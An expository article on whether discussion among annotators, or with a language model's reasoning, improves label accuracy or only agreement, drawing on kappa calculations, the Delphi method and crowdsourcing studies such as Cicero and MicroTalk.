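# Does discussing a model's reasoning improve annotation? Agreement, accuracy and where the gains fail

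## How labels are judged and how annotators deliberate

Data annotation means adding information to raw data so that people can use it, most often to train or test an AI model. An annotator might mark a product review as sarcastic or sincere, draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts such tasks into labelling (naming or categorising what is there), evaluation (judging an item by a rubric or by preference) and production (writing something new, such as a caption). The annotators may be subject experts, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online or, increasingly, AI models. They work from written guidelines, but two annotators with the same guidelines often label the same item differently.

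When annotators disagree about an item, a common remedy is to have them discuss it. Annotators can now also read a language model's written reasoning about the item or debate the item with a model. These remedies tend to increase agreement. It is harder to tell whether they also improve accuracy, because a team can compute agreement from the labels alone but needs an outside standard to compute accuracy.

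### What the labels are for

During training, a model learns to reproduce labels. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam. Chatbots learn partly from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between model outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot.

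Evaluations treat human labels as the correct answers. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguistic annotators read 1,479 model-written summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings and mark each of the 3,966 sentences as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The researchers used these labels to compare the error rates of the models that wrote the summaries and to test how well models could spot the errors. If an annotator wrongly marks a sentence as inconsistent, the model that wrote it looks worse than it is, and any other model that judged the sentence correctly is scored as wrong. Some annotators marked sentences as inconsistent merely because the summary was incomplete or off topic, and the researchers had to go back through the annotators' written explanations to remove these false alarms.

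That review was a form of adjudication, which means resolving a disagreement into one final label by discussion, by vote or by a third person. Gold labels are labels that a team treats as correct and has fixed independently of the annotators under study. Experts often produce them, usually for only part of the data. As Harvey and colleagues note, if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need to annotate. For items without gold labels, most teams collect several labels, keep the majority label, and take a high rate of agreement as a sign that the labels are good.

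### Why annotators disagree

Sometimes one annotator has simply made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten members of annotation teams, who mostly attributed such errors to tiredness or to shortcuts like judging the mood of a text by its keywords. Error is one of five sources of trouble in the paper's scheme.

The guidelines may be too vague to settle the label. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where an annotator can mark Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the guidelines cover cities that stand for governments. The item may also lack the necessary information. A post that contains a reclaimed slur (an insult that its targets have taken over for their own use) may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it, which the text alone does not reveal. In other tasks the label depends on the annotator's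 own values and beliefs, so two careful people with all the information can still differ. The last source in Harvey and colleagues' list is identity, which means that it matters who does the labelling. For example, a model's choice between two answers is of no use to a team that wants to know what people prefer.

The mix of causes behind annotator disagreement varies a good deal by task. For offensive language, earlier work reviewed in the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that subjectivity was the main cause. For the names of people, places and organisations, *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) attributed 41.5% of disagreements to annotator error. That figure depends partly on which guidelines apply, since many of the errors broke a guideline written for Bavarian text but would have been acceptable under some versions of the English guidelines.

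The cause of a disagreement limits what discussion can achieve. A colleague can point out an overlooked word, but two strangers can't work out who wrote the post with the slur by discussing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay for them, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a fault in the instructions or the data.

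### Agreement is not accuracy

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the other: if 95 of 100 messages are harmless, two annotators who mark nearly everything harmless without reading it will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

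κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is used for a fixed number of annotators greater than two. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones.

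In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no items, 50 are truly yes and 50 truly no. Two annotators each label 80% of them correctly, and their errors are independent and fall evenly on both kinds of item. Both are right on 64 items (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). With only two labels, they also agree on the 4 they both get wrong, so observed agreement is 0.68. Each annotator says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36.

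The two annotators then discuss the 32 items on which they disagreed and settle every one, getting a share q of them right. They now agree on all 100 items, so κ is 1, and it would be 1 even if the more stubborn annotator had won every argument. Accuracy is (64 + 32q)%.

| Share of splits settled correctly (q) | κ after discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
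| 0.75 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 96% |

Discussion breaks even when it resolves half of the splits correctly (q = 0.5), because each annotator was already right on 16 of the 32. Below that point, the two agree on every item, but their labels are less accurate than those either produced alone. They never discuss the 4 errors they share, because nothing marks those items as doubtful, so even flawless discussion raises accuracy only to 96%.

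If a third independent annotator, also 80% accurate, settles each split with a vote and without discussion, q is 0.8 and accuracy is 89.6%. A pair who reach the right label through discussion on three out of four splits therefore do better than a single annotator but slightly worse than a pair with a tie-breaker.

It is also optimistic to assume that the annotators' errors are independent. If the guidelines mislead both annotators in the same way, they might share 12 errors instead of 4, while each remains 80% accurate. They are then both right on 72 items and disagree on only 16, and κ before discussion is 0.68. Agreement is much higher than in the original case, but accuracy is the same, and the maximum accuracy they can reach through discussion drops to 88%. Harvey and colleagues warn of this problem: annotators can agree with one another while systematically misreading the concept.

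Real values of κ are often no higher than the 0.36 in the example. After a practice session and several pilot rounds with individual feedback, Tang and colleagues' annotators reached a κ for factual consistency of 0.42 on the interviews and 0.34 on the council meetings. They also rated relevance from 1 to 5, but agreement stayed low, and the researchers collapsed the scale to two levels. κ was then 0.25 on the interviews and 0.37 on the council meetings. A team can thus change its κ by redrawing the categories, even if no annotator changes their mind about any item.

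There is no settled threshold for a good agreement score. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed measured agreement and tried to raise it, though several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels. They felt they needed the number for outsiders to accept their data. An inexpensive additional check would be to give the same annotator the same item again later, which may help distinguish random slips from stable differences of opinion. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers reporting this check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

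### The Delphi method

People tried to pool judgements without the drawbacks of a meeting long before language models existed. The best-known approach is the Delphi method, which grew out of work in 1953 at RAND, an American research institute. Group members answer separately and remain anonymous to each other throughout. After each round, an organiser shows them the group's answers, usually as a statistical summary, and they answer again. The group's final answer is an aggregate of the last round, such as the median. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explained that the design was meant to avoid three problems with face-to-face discussion: the person who talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know; much of the talk serves interests other than solving the problem; and people conform under pressure.

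Dalkey tested the procedure on 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, using about 350 almanac-type questions whose answers the experimenters knew. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), an earlier summary of the RAND work, adds that opinions converged in most cases, mainly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rose with further rounds wherever the researchers could check it. That qualification matters because users of Delphi mostly wanted forecasts, which nobody could check at the time. Sackman, also at RAND, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

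The almanac results carry over to annotation only in part. Dalkey's students gave numbers, which can move a little closer to the truth, whereas a yes/no label is either right or wrong and the median of several such labels is just the majority vote. The sequence of independent judgement, feedback and revision has carried over.

### Three arrangements for deliberation

Deliberation here means exchanging reasons about an item and then having the chance to change one's label. Setups differ in whose reasons the annotator sees and whether the annotator can reply.

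The oldest arrangement has annotators discuss labels with one another. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers do this in four stages that began an hour apart. The workers first labelled ten texts alone, stated how confident they were, highlighted their evidence and guessed whether others would disagree and why. Software then placed them under pseudonyms in groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. They argued by live text chat over two rounds, and each had to comment at least once per round. Each worker then privately chose a final label and could also declare the case irresolvable. They saw what the others had decided only in the last stage. The private choice and the "irresolvable" option were meant to reduce the pressure to agree. The workflow borrows Delphi's anonymity and rounds but lets people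 talk freely.

This is a slow way to label text. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) note in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* that workers in that study spent up to four hours on ten items, and that live discussion suffers when people drop out.

In a second arrangement, annotators read a model's reasoning and have no contact with other annotators. *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a protocol in which annotators first label every utterance without help, not knowing that a second pass will follow. They then go through the utterances again with a model's step-by-step analysis of each one and a few examples that the model has made up for each category. The model's own label stays hidden to limit anchoring, the pull of a suggestion that a person sees before or while judging. Annotators are told to revise a label only if the analysis brings out a cue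 they had missed or clears up an unclear boundary. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava liken the procedure to Delphi, with the model's explanation in place of feedback from peers. However, Delphi feedback sums up many independent judgements, whereas here all the annotators read the same text from one source and are exposed to the same errors. The study measured agreement and left accuracy to later work.

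Khadar and colleagues built the third arrangement, in which the annotator argues with a model in a Socratic dialogue. The model's questions prompt the annotator to defend a label and the evidence for it. The researchers limited the model to asking questions so that the annotator's own view would stay central and the model would have fewer chances to introduce false claims or biases. The annotator can answer back, as in a group, and work at any hour, as when reading alone.

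The arrangements can also differ in which labels they open to revision. In the 100-item example, the two annotators discussed only the 32 items they disagreed on, so they could not change the 64 labels both had right or the 4 both had wrong. Showing them model reasoning on every item opens all 100 to revision. This could correct some of the 4 shared errors, which discussing only disagreements cannot do. It could also lead both annotators to abandon a correct label, and the error would not show up in κ because they would agree before and after. Accuracy could then fall below 64%, the minimum when only disagreements are discussed.

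### Reasoning as an aid and as the item

In the arrangements with a model, annotators use the model's reasoning to help them label something else, such as a review or a line of conversation. In a growing number of projects, they instead label the contents of a reasoning trace, which is a full record of a model's reasoning.

*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with traces that models produced while answering multiple-choice questions designed to expose social stereotypes. One of the behaviours labelled was group assumption, where the model attributes a trait to a social group without grounds in the question, such as speculating that an obese man is waiting outside because he is too lazy to play. Another was overthinking, where the model keeps second-guessing itself or returns to the same answer options more than three times. Two annotators independently labelled 100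 traces, and the researchers used these labels to check DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that would label the rest. Its κ with the human labels was between 0.64 and 0.84 for four behaviours and between 0.30 and 0.46 for two more. The researchers dropped two other behaviours for which κ stayed below 0.3, then used the model's labels for 250,976 traces. Because the model was judged against the human labels, a misreading that both annotators shared would have counted as correct.

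The risks of relying on a model's reasoning depend on whether annotators are labeling the reasoning itself or using it to label something else. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that a trace may not faithfully represent the computation behind the model's answer. That is acceptable when annotators label a trace for overthinking, because the repetition is in the text either way. Annotators who use the reasoning to label something else need it to be correct, and it can be wrong even when the model's verdict is right. Tang and colleagues took sentences that both a model and a human annotator had marked as inconsistent with the source, 20 for each of six models, and compared the model's explanation with the human one. GPT-4, the best of the six, gave a correct explanation 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 50% of the time.

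## Three views on whether annotators should converge

Many annotation projects begin much as *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* recommends. At least two experts label a sample of the data independently, compute their agreement, and then discuss the items they labeled differently to find out which definitions are unclear. Few people object to this, but views differ on whether annotators should change their labels after hearing a colleague's reasons or reading a model's.

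The repair view is that deliberation corrects mistakes, so annotators should revise their labels. The independence view is that labels look more trustworthy than they are when contact between annotators has made them more alike. Perspectivism holds that some items have several valid labels and that a dataset should keep them. Many researchers hold parts of more than one view.

### Deliberation repairs labels

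The repair view rests on three premises. The first is that many disagreements arise because someone overlooked evidence in the item or misread a definition. The second is that annotators can check a colleague's reason against the item and the guidelines, which they can't do with a vote alone. The third is that correct reasons pass such checks more often than incorrect ones. If all three are true, discussion moves more labels towards the right answer than away from it.

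Suppose three annotators have to decide whether the sentence "She commuted to Boston for ten years" supports the claim that she lived in Boston. Two say yes. The third points out that people commute to places where they don't live. The other two see at once that this is right, and the label changes to no, although a majority vote would have made it yes.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Most of their label changes marked a contradiction, which suggests that one expert had missed it. This fits the repair view well, because a colleague can point to the conflicting passages. The experts left a few items unresolved, and according to the paper, these may reflect real variation in how people label.

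Voting does worst on hard items, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win when each annotator is wrong more often than right. If each annotator has a 40% chance of getting a yes/no item right, a majority of three independent annotators is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25% of the time. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) give this as their main objection to collecting more labels. They add that statistical methods for combining votes are also likely to produce the wrong answer when a large majority of annotators is confused.

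Their own system, also called Cicero, pairs crowdworkers who have given different answers to the same question and lets them argue by text chat. Earlier systems showed each worker a counterargument that someone else had written in advance. In a live chat, workers can respond to each other's actual reasoning, and may uncover misunderstandings that emerge only after several turns. Chen and colleagues also rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names, because workers in their pilots argued more persuasively when they cited the guidelines. Either worker can end the chat without agreeing. The system is meant for objective questions, where one answer is correct whatever the workers conclude.

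Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) take the repair view further in *Annotator in the Loop*. Their annotators marked online comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. The researchers regard this as interpretation and object that annotators who work alone never get the chance to reach a shared understanding of such concepts. They suggest that a "correct" label may be one that annotators reach through deliberation, even if it departs from the fixed instructions.

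This claim differs from Chen and colleagues'. Researchers can use gold labels to show that discussion made the labels worse only if the right answer exists before anyone speaks and is not decided by the deliberation. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues offer higher agreement as evidence for their method, although they also note that agreement does not show whether the concept itself is valid.

This argument depends mostly on the premise that correct reasons tend to win. In the earlier example of two annotators, discussion helped only if it settled more than half of the disputed items correctly. An annotator could instead win by being more confident, fluent or stubborn. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that participants may need training in how to argue, and that people with different perspectives can disagree even when the guidelines are clear.

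### Convergence misleads

The independence view starts from averaging. If people's judgements are largely unbiased and independent, their average tends to be better than the individual judgements, because some people guess too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) traces these standard conditions to Francis Galton's work of 1907.

Correlated errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose that n annotators rate an item on a numerical scale, that their errors have mean zero and variance σ², and that the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

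σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the team grows. With ρ = 0.25 it never falls below σ²/4, so a thousand annotators do no better than four independent ones. The formula also leaves out bias. If everyone rates too high by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount however many people contribute.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for majority voting to work well on yes/no and other categorical labels: each judge must be right more often than chance, and the judges' errors must not be highly correlated. When both conditions hold, agreement is a sign that an answer is correct. The procedure named in the title relies on this, since it accepts a decision whenever a person and a machine independently reach the same one.

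A small calculation shows how contact weakens that sign. Suppose the earlier two annotators are each 80% accurate, but on some share of the items the second copies the first one's label without judging the item.

| Share of labels copied | κ | Accuracy of each annotator | Chance that an agreed label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% | 80% |

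As copying increases, κ rises from poor to perfect, but neither annotator becomes more accurate. Copying every label raises the number of errors that both annotators agree on from 4 in 100 items to 20, and it removes the 32 disagreements that someone could have investigated.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) points out that judgements also become correlated when people consult the same decision aid, such as a forecast or a calculator. A model's reasoning is such an aid if every annotator reads the same text, so its errors can spread to all of them even if they never talk to each other.

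People also have difficulty noticing errors they share with an adviser. Without feedback on the right answers, they may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that agreement is a reasonable guide only if the person and the adviser judge independently. An adviser who shares a person's biases will agree often and make the same mistakes. In annotation, a model could likewise seem reliable because it repeats the annotator's own misreading.

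Some projects already protect annotators' independence. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked bilingual annotators whether two reasoning traces in different languages reached an answer by the same reasoning. To keep judgements independent, the annotation guide prohibited discussing items during labelling, but it allowed one short meeting beforehand, after everyone had labelled a shared practice set, to compare judgements and settle the wording of edge cases. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which used models to help label what a sentence reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The output still helped by adding labels they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

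Another precaution is to report agreement from before adjudication, since settling every dispute automatically brings κ to 1. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) had two people judge whether an intervention inside a model had corrected its false answers. They reported the earlier figures because, they said, these reflect how reliably people can apply the rubric, whereas later ones would reflect consensus reached by discussion. *CUA-SWE* (2026), on AI agents that repair software, and *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), on errors in multi-step reasoning, also report agreement from before adjudication. All three studies then adjudicated. Someone who holds the independence view can therefore accept discussion as a way to choose a final label, as long as nobody presents the consensus as independent confirmation.

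Supporters of the repair view can reply that many experiments on social influence let people see one another's answers without discussing them, as Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) observe in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. According to *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013), Lorenz and colleagues found in one such experiment that social influence made people's beliefs more similar but not more accurate. People who see only an answer can do little except move towards it or ignore it, but hearing a reason may teach them something about the question.

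Navajas and colleagues had a large audience estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of a few groups' consensus answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. After discussion, answers within each group were closer together but differed more between groups, so combining several groups still brought in varied opinions. A single group's consensus, however, was no better than the average of five independent answers. An annotation team that holds one discussion and keeps the result is like that single group.

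These were numerical estimates, so the result may not carry over to categories. But it suggests a compromise in which several groups discuss an item separately and the team then combines their labels. Schaekermann and colleagues had more than one group deliberate on the same case. Giving every group the same model-written argument would weaken this arrangement.

The independence view is also incomplete, because correlation removes the benefit of averaging but doesn't necessarily make anyone less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a formal model that the net effect of influence depends on how varied the initial opinions are and how far they are from the truth. Annotators who all read the same correct explanation will agree for a good reason. Statistically, agreement after contact is weak evidence of accuracy, and accuracy could have gone up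 or down.

### Disagreement is information

Perspectivists argue that some items have no single right label, whereas the other two views assume that every item has one. They argue that people with different experiences can read the same item differently without anyone making a mistake, and that a single final label hides this disagreement. A system trained on such labels will tend to reproduce the judgement of whichever group had the most annotators or the most influence.

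*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025 and gives several examples of disagreement between groups. Annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Men rating how safe a street feels miss risks that women experience. People from a region often call an exaggerated depiction of it harmful, while outsiders may find it representative. Discussion could help each side understand the other in these cases, but neither has overlooked a fact that would settle the label. Munir and colleagues object to the common practice of treating annotators as "noisy sensors" that each give an imperfect reading of one true value, because statistical corrections based on that assumption count a minority's view as error.

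Their other argument concerns pay and would apply even to items with one right answer. A requester, the person or company that commissions the labels, can refuse to pay for work that looks wrong. The worker usually doesn't know how the requester will judge an answer but can guess what the requester expects, so it is safest to give that answer. Munir and colleagues call this performative alignment and argue that it occurs especially among workers in the Global South, who suppress their own cultural knowledge to avoid losing pay. The labels then agree because the workers have all made the same guess about the requester. Managers who refuse to pay for low-agreement labels, like those mentioned earlier, create this incentive.

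This is also a problem for the independence view, because annotators' judgements are not independent if they are all trying to please the same client, even when they are forbidden to talk. Forbidding discussion may even remove a chance to find out that several of them privately disagree with the expected answer.

Discussion can also put pressure on annotators to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research in which people who saw where they disagreed moved closer together, for reasons that ranged from real agreement to appeasement. They also recognized that workers might give conventional answers at the start to avoid the extra work of discussing disputed items. To remove that incentive, they gave workers with few disputes other texts to label, so that everyone had the same amount of work.

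The review by Munir and colleagues explains how consensus can mislead, but it groups papers by theme and does not estimate what share of agreed labels reflects pressure from requesters. They also overstate their case when they claim that high agreement scores require a team to eliminate dissenting annotators or labels, since people also agree when an item is easy or a guideline is clear. They still recommend discussion, in the form of structured deliberation in which the reasons for each label become part of the data, and they credit it with improving accuracy and reducing anchoring on AI suggestions.

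It is hard to show that a particular disagreement is worth keeping. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used pilot items to clarify its guidelines and then had five people label each item independently. The five almost never gave five different labels, and the paper concludes that the remaining disagreements came from boundary cases rather than unclear guidelines. This does not quite follow, because a rule with two plausible readings would split the annotators into two groups, which a check for five different labels would miss.

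Perspectivists accept that some disagreements need fixing. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) gives the example of annotators who differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. It recommends an "unsure" option and space for comments, so that the people running the task can find such ambiguities and clarify them. For disagreements that remain, researchers can train and test models on the whole spread of labels.

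One project can also combine these positions. Schaekermann and colleagues used discussion to improve labels but held that it should not always end in consensus. Khadar and colleagues' Socratic dialogue system combines parts of the repair view with parts of perspectivism.

### Where the views part

Five questions separate the three views, and evidence bears on each of them to some degree.

1. Does discussion make labels more accurate? The repair view predicts that it does, at least on items where someone can point to the decisive evidence. The independence view warns that agreement may rise while accuracy stays the same or falls. Only gold labels can settle this, so any answer is limited to items that have one right label.

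2. Does a model's reasoning inform annotators or only align them? Agreement would rise in both cases, which makes κ useless for telling them apart.

3. Do people catch the model's errors? The repair view needs annotators to reject bad reasons, and that may be harder when the reasons come from a model that writes fluently about everything. Munir and colleagues report that workers tend to confirm a plausible machine suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort.

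4. Does a shared understanding carry over to new items? Chen and colleagues expect workers who clear up a misconception to do better on later questions. If they do, a team could hold its discussions on practice items and label the rest independently, as Sun and colleagues' annotators did, and much of the quarrel between the repair and independence views would disappear.

5. Is one label per item the right goal? The first four questions mostly take for granted that it is. For a perspectivist, a procedure could do well on all of them and still produce a worse dataset, because it would have replaced several valid answers with one.

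## Does discussion among annotators make labels more accurate?

Even with gold labels, comparing accuracy before and after discussion can't show that the discussion caused any improvement. Annotators may also correct a mistake because they looked at a difficult sentence again, or because they learned that others chose a different label. An experiment therefore needs one comparison group that reconsiders its labels and another that learns of the disagreement, both without discussion. Schaekermann and colleagues included both groups in their 2018 experiment with four timed stages.

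### Discussion against a second look

In the first of the experiment's two tasks, workers judged whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers took reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two, and kept the 40 shortest. In the second, the relation task, workers read 40 sentences and judged whether each one stated that a particular person had lived, or had died, in a particular place. Official guidelines define both relations. Gold labels were available for 25 of the sentences, and all the findings about accuracy come from those 25.

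In the main condition, 316 workers discussed their disagreements before reconsidering their labels. In a second condition, 26 workers saw how their group had split and reconsidered without discussing it. In a third, 24 workers reconsidered without knowing anything about the others' labels. The baseline was workers' first-stage labels.

The researchers scored each worker with F1, which combines precision (the share of the worker's yes labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true yes items that the worker labeled yes).

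F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't directly count correct negative labels.

In pairwise comparisons, workers scored significantly higher after discussion than at baseline (p < 0.01), after a second look alone (p < 0.001) or after a second look and being told of the disagreement (p < 0.05). The other three sets of labels did not differ detectably from one another. An analysis of variance across all four sets gave F(3, 115) = 6.42 (p < 0.001). This is good evidence for the repair view, because it suggests that exchanging reasons raised scores in a way that time and awareness of the disagreement did not.

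The comparison groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from a second look. It is also unclear how people were assigned to them. The paper describes the assignment as random, but it gives 316 as both the total number of recruits and the size of the discussion condition alone.

A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped "irresolvable" answers from the scoring, on the grounds that these were neither right nor wrong. The baseline labels had no such option. Suppose a worker judges ten sentences, of which five are truly yes. She labels five as yes and gets three of those right, so her precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. After the discussion, she declares one of her wrong yes labels and one of her wrong no labels irresolvable. Her precision and recall are now both 3/4 and her F1 is 0.75, although she has not corrected any labels. Recognising a doubtful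 case is useful, but it is not the same as labelling it correctly.

Payment may also have affected the results. The researchers offered $0.50 for each dispute in which every group member ended on the expert answer, which could also be "irresolvable". Few cases had an expert answer, so they eventually paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. Workers had a reason to agree even if they didn't know this, because a group that stayed split could never earn the bonus. They still had that incentive when they made their final choices privately. The bonus cannot explain why groups agreed on correct labels in particular, but it may have made people argue more carefully than annotators usually would.

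Finally, about 13% of participants did only the first stage, and the researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups because too few members were still active or the active members all agreed with each other. The people who came back each hour for the next stage may have been more conscientious than the average crowdworker.

### Which disputes people could settle

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if every group member privately chose the same one of the two original labels. They analysed 308 groups, of which 206 had two workers against one. The other 102 had lost a member, leaving one against one. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a resolution (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). They used a second model, limited to resolved cases with gold labels, to estimate how each factor changed the odds that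 the resolution was correct. The table shows their coefficients converted into multipliers of the odds, so a value below 1 means the outcome became less likely. A dash means the factor was not a significant predictor in that model.

| Factor | Odds of resolving the case | Odds that the resolution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Workers call the case subjective | × 0.12 | – |
| Workers blame a fuzzy definition | × 0.23 | – |
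| Workers blame contradictory evidence | × 0.23 | – |
| Members contribute equally | × 0.23 | × 0.03 |
| Two against one, rather than one against one | × 0.51 | – |
| Workers blame missing context | – | × 18 |
| Workers say the case needs expertise | – | × 0.02 |

For each reason, the multiplier compares a group in which everyone gave that reason with a group in which nobody did. These comparisons are extreme and the estimates are rough, particularly in the last column. The standard error for missing context implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 300. The researchers also used a stepwise procedure to choose which factors to keep, which tends to make the remaining ones look more certain than they are.

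The first three rows fit the earlier point that discussion can fix an oversight but can't supply a definition. However, workers chose these reasons after the discussion, so they may have decided that a case was subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

The missing-context result is easier to explain, because the relation guidelines told workers not to infer anything beyond the sentence. A group that noticed missing context had probably understood this rule. Before the discussion, 49% of workers on the relation task expected missing context to cause disagreement. Afterwards, 24% named it as the cause, which may mean that the discussion reminded some of them of the rule.

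Surprisingly, when annotators contributed equally to a discussion, they were less likely to resolve their disagreement and less likely to reach a correct resolution. Most advice on group discussion favours balance, and Delphi's designers distrusted talkative members. Perhaps one person often knew the relevant rule and explained it, and the others accepted it in a few words. Hard cases may also have led to more balanced discussions because both sides had a lot to say. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

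Sarcasm disputes were estimated to be slightly more likely to be resolved than relation disputes, but the difference was not significant. Workers had initially disagreed more about sarcasm, and some complained afterwards that nobody had told them what counts as a sarcastic review. Since they could still agree on a label, a team can't infer from a successful discussion that the item had one right answer.

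In groups that initially split two to one, the majority could have pressured the dissenter into agreeing. The researchers compared how often these groups ended on the original majority label with how often they did not. They found no significant difference (χ² = 0.60, N = 136, p = 0.44) and concluded that their workflow discourages groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with the group.

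The test can't support that conclusion. With 136 cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate pull towards the majority. The researchers also counted unresolved cases as "not the majority", along with cases in which the dissenter persuaded the others, so the majority could have won most of the settled disputes and still prevailed in only half of all cases. And an even split is desirable only if the majority was wrong about half the time, which the researchers did not check.

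### Good arguments and persuasive ones

The relation sentences came from *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), an earlier experiment on written arguments. Crowdworkers judged whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Some rules in the guidelines are counterintuitive. For instance, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city does not count as living there.

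Their system breaks an argument into three small tasks that workers can do at different times. Each worker first answers the question, and some then write a justification. If an earlier worker justified the opposite answer, the current worker sees that justification and then confirms or changes their own answer.

In the main test of individual accuracy, 51 workers only answered the questions, while 116 also justified and reconsidered their answers. Accuracy was 59% in the first group and 71% in the second (p = 0.0003). But the second group had already reached 66% before seeing any counterarguments, so 7 of the 12 points came from something other than the exchange of reasons. Writing justifications may have made people think harder, or a different sort of worker may have stayed for the more demanding version, which Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out.

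The arguments in that test were also better than those a worker would normally see, because the researchers had selected them from the most accurate workers in a previous run. In an early prototype, almost as many workers switched away from a correct answer after reading a bad argument as switched to one after reading a good argument. That is close to the break-even point in the 100-item example, where many labels change but accuracy does not improve. The researchers also showed workers an argument for each side before they answered, but this did not make a correct answer more likely.

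A further test compared arguments by other workers with arguments the researchers wrote. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading the researchers'. Among the 107 answers that changed, the share that moved to the correct answer was about the same for both kinds of argument (p = 0.92). Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The researchers' arguments changed answers more often, but those changes were no more likely to be to the correct answer, which fits poorly with the repair view's premise that correct reasons win because people can check them.

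Drapeau and colleagues looked for workers who resist bad arguments. They measured the reading difficulty of the justifications workers wrote during training and selected those who scored above the median at least four times out of five. These "discerning workers" improved from 63% accuracy before reconsidering to 78% afterwards. The filter made almost no difference to the accuracy of first answers, so it seems to have selected people who were good at judging arguments rather than people who already knew the rules.

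When Chen and colleagues later tried a similar filter in pilots for Cicero, their live-chat system, it had only a limited effect and they lost many workers. They also found that many early discussions were useless because one or both workers did not understand the basic instructions, so they trained workers instead. New workers took a quiz on the guidelines, with feedback on each answer, and those who kept failing could not continue. They also practised picking the best justification from a list in which the bad options cited the wrong rule or inferred too much from the sentence.

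Cicero never pairs the same two workers on the same question twice, but a worker may have to defend the same answer against several opponents in turn. Discussions can continue until every pair of workers who disagree has talked, so answers tend strongly to converge. Whether accuracy also improves depends on how often workers switch to the correct answer rather than away from it.

Chen and colleagues compared live chat with their own version of the written workflow. They used 23 "lived in" sentences, most of them from the earlier experiment, and admitted only workers who answered all the simple gold questions correctly. Across three batches, 38 people took part in discussions and 12 others read written counterarguments. Average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with discussion and by 6.8 points with written counterarguments (p = 0.0143).

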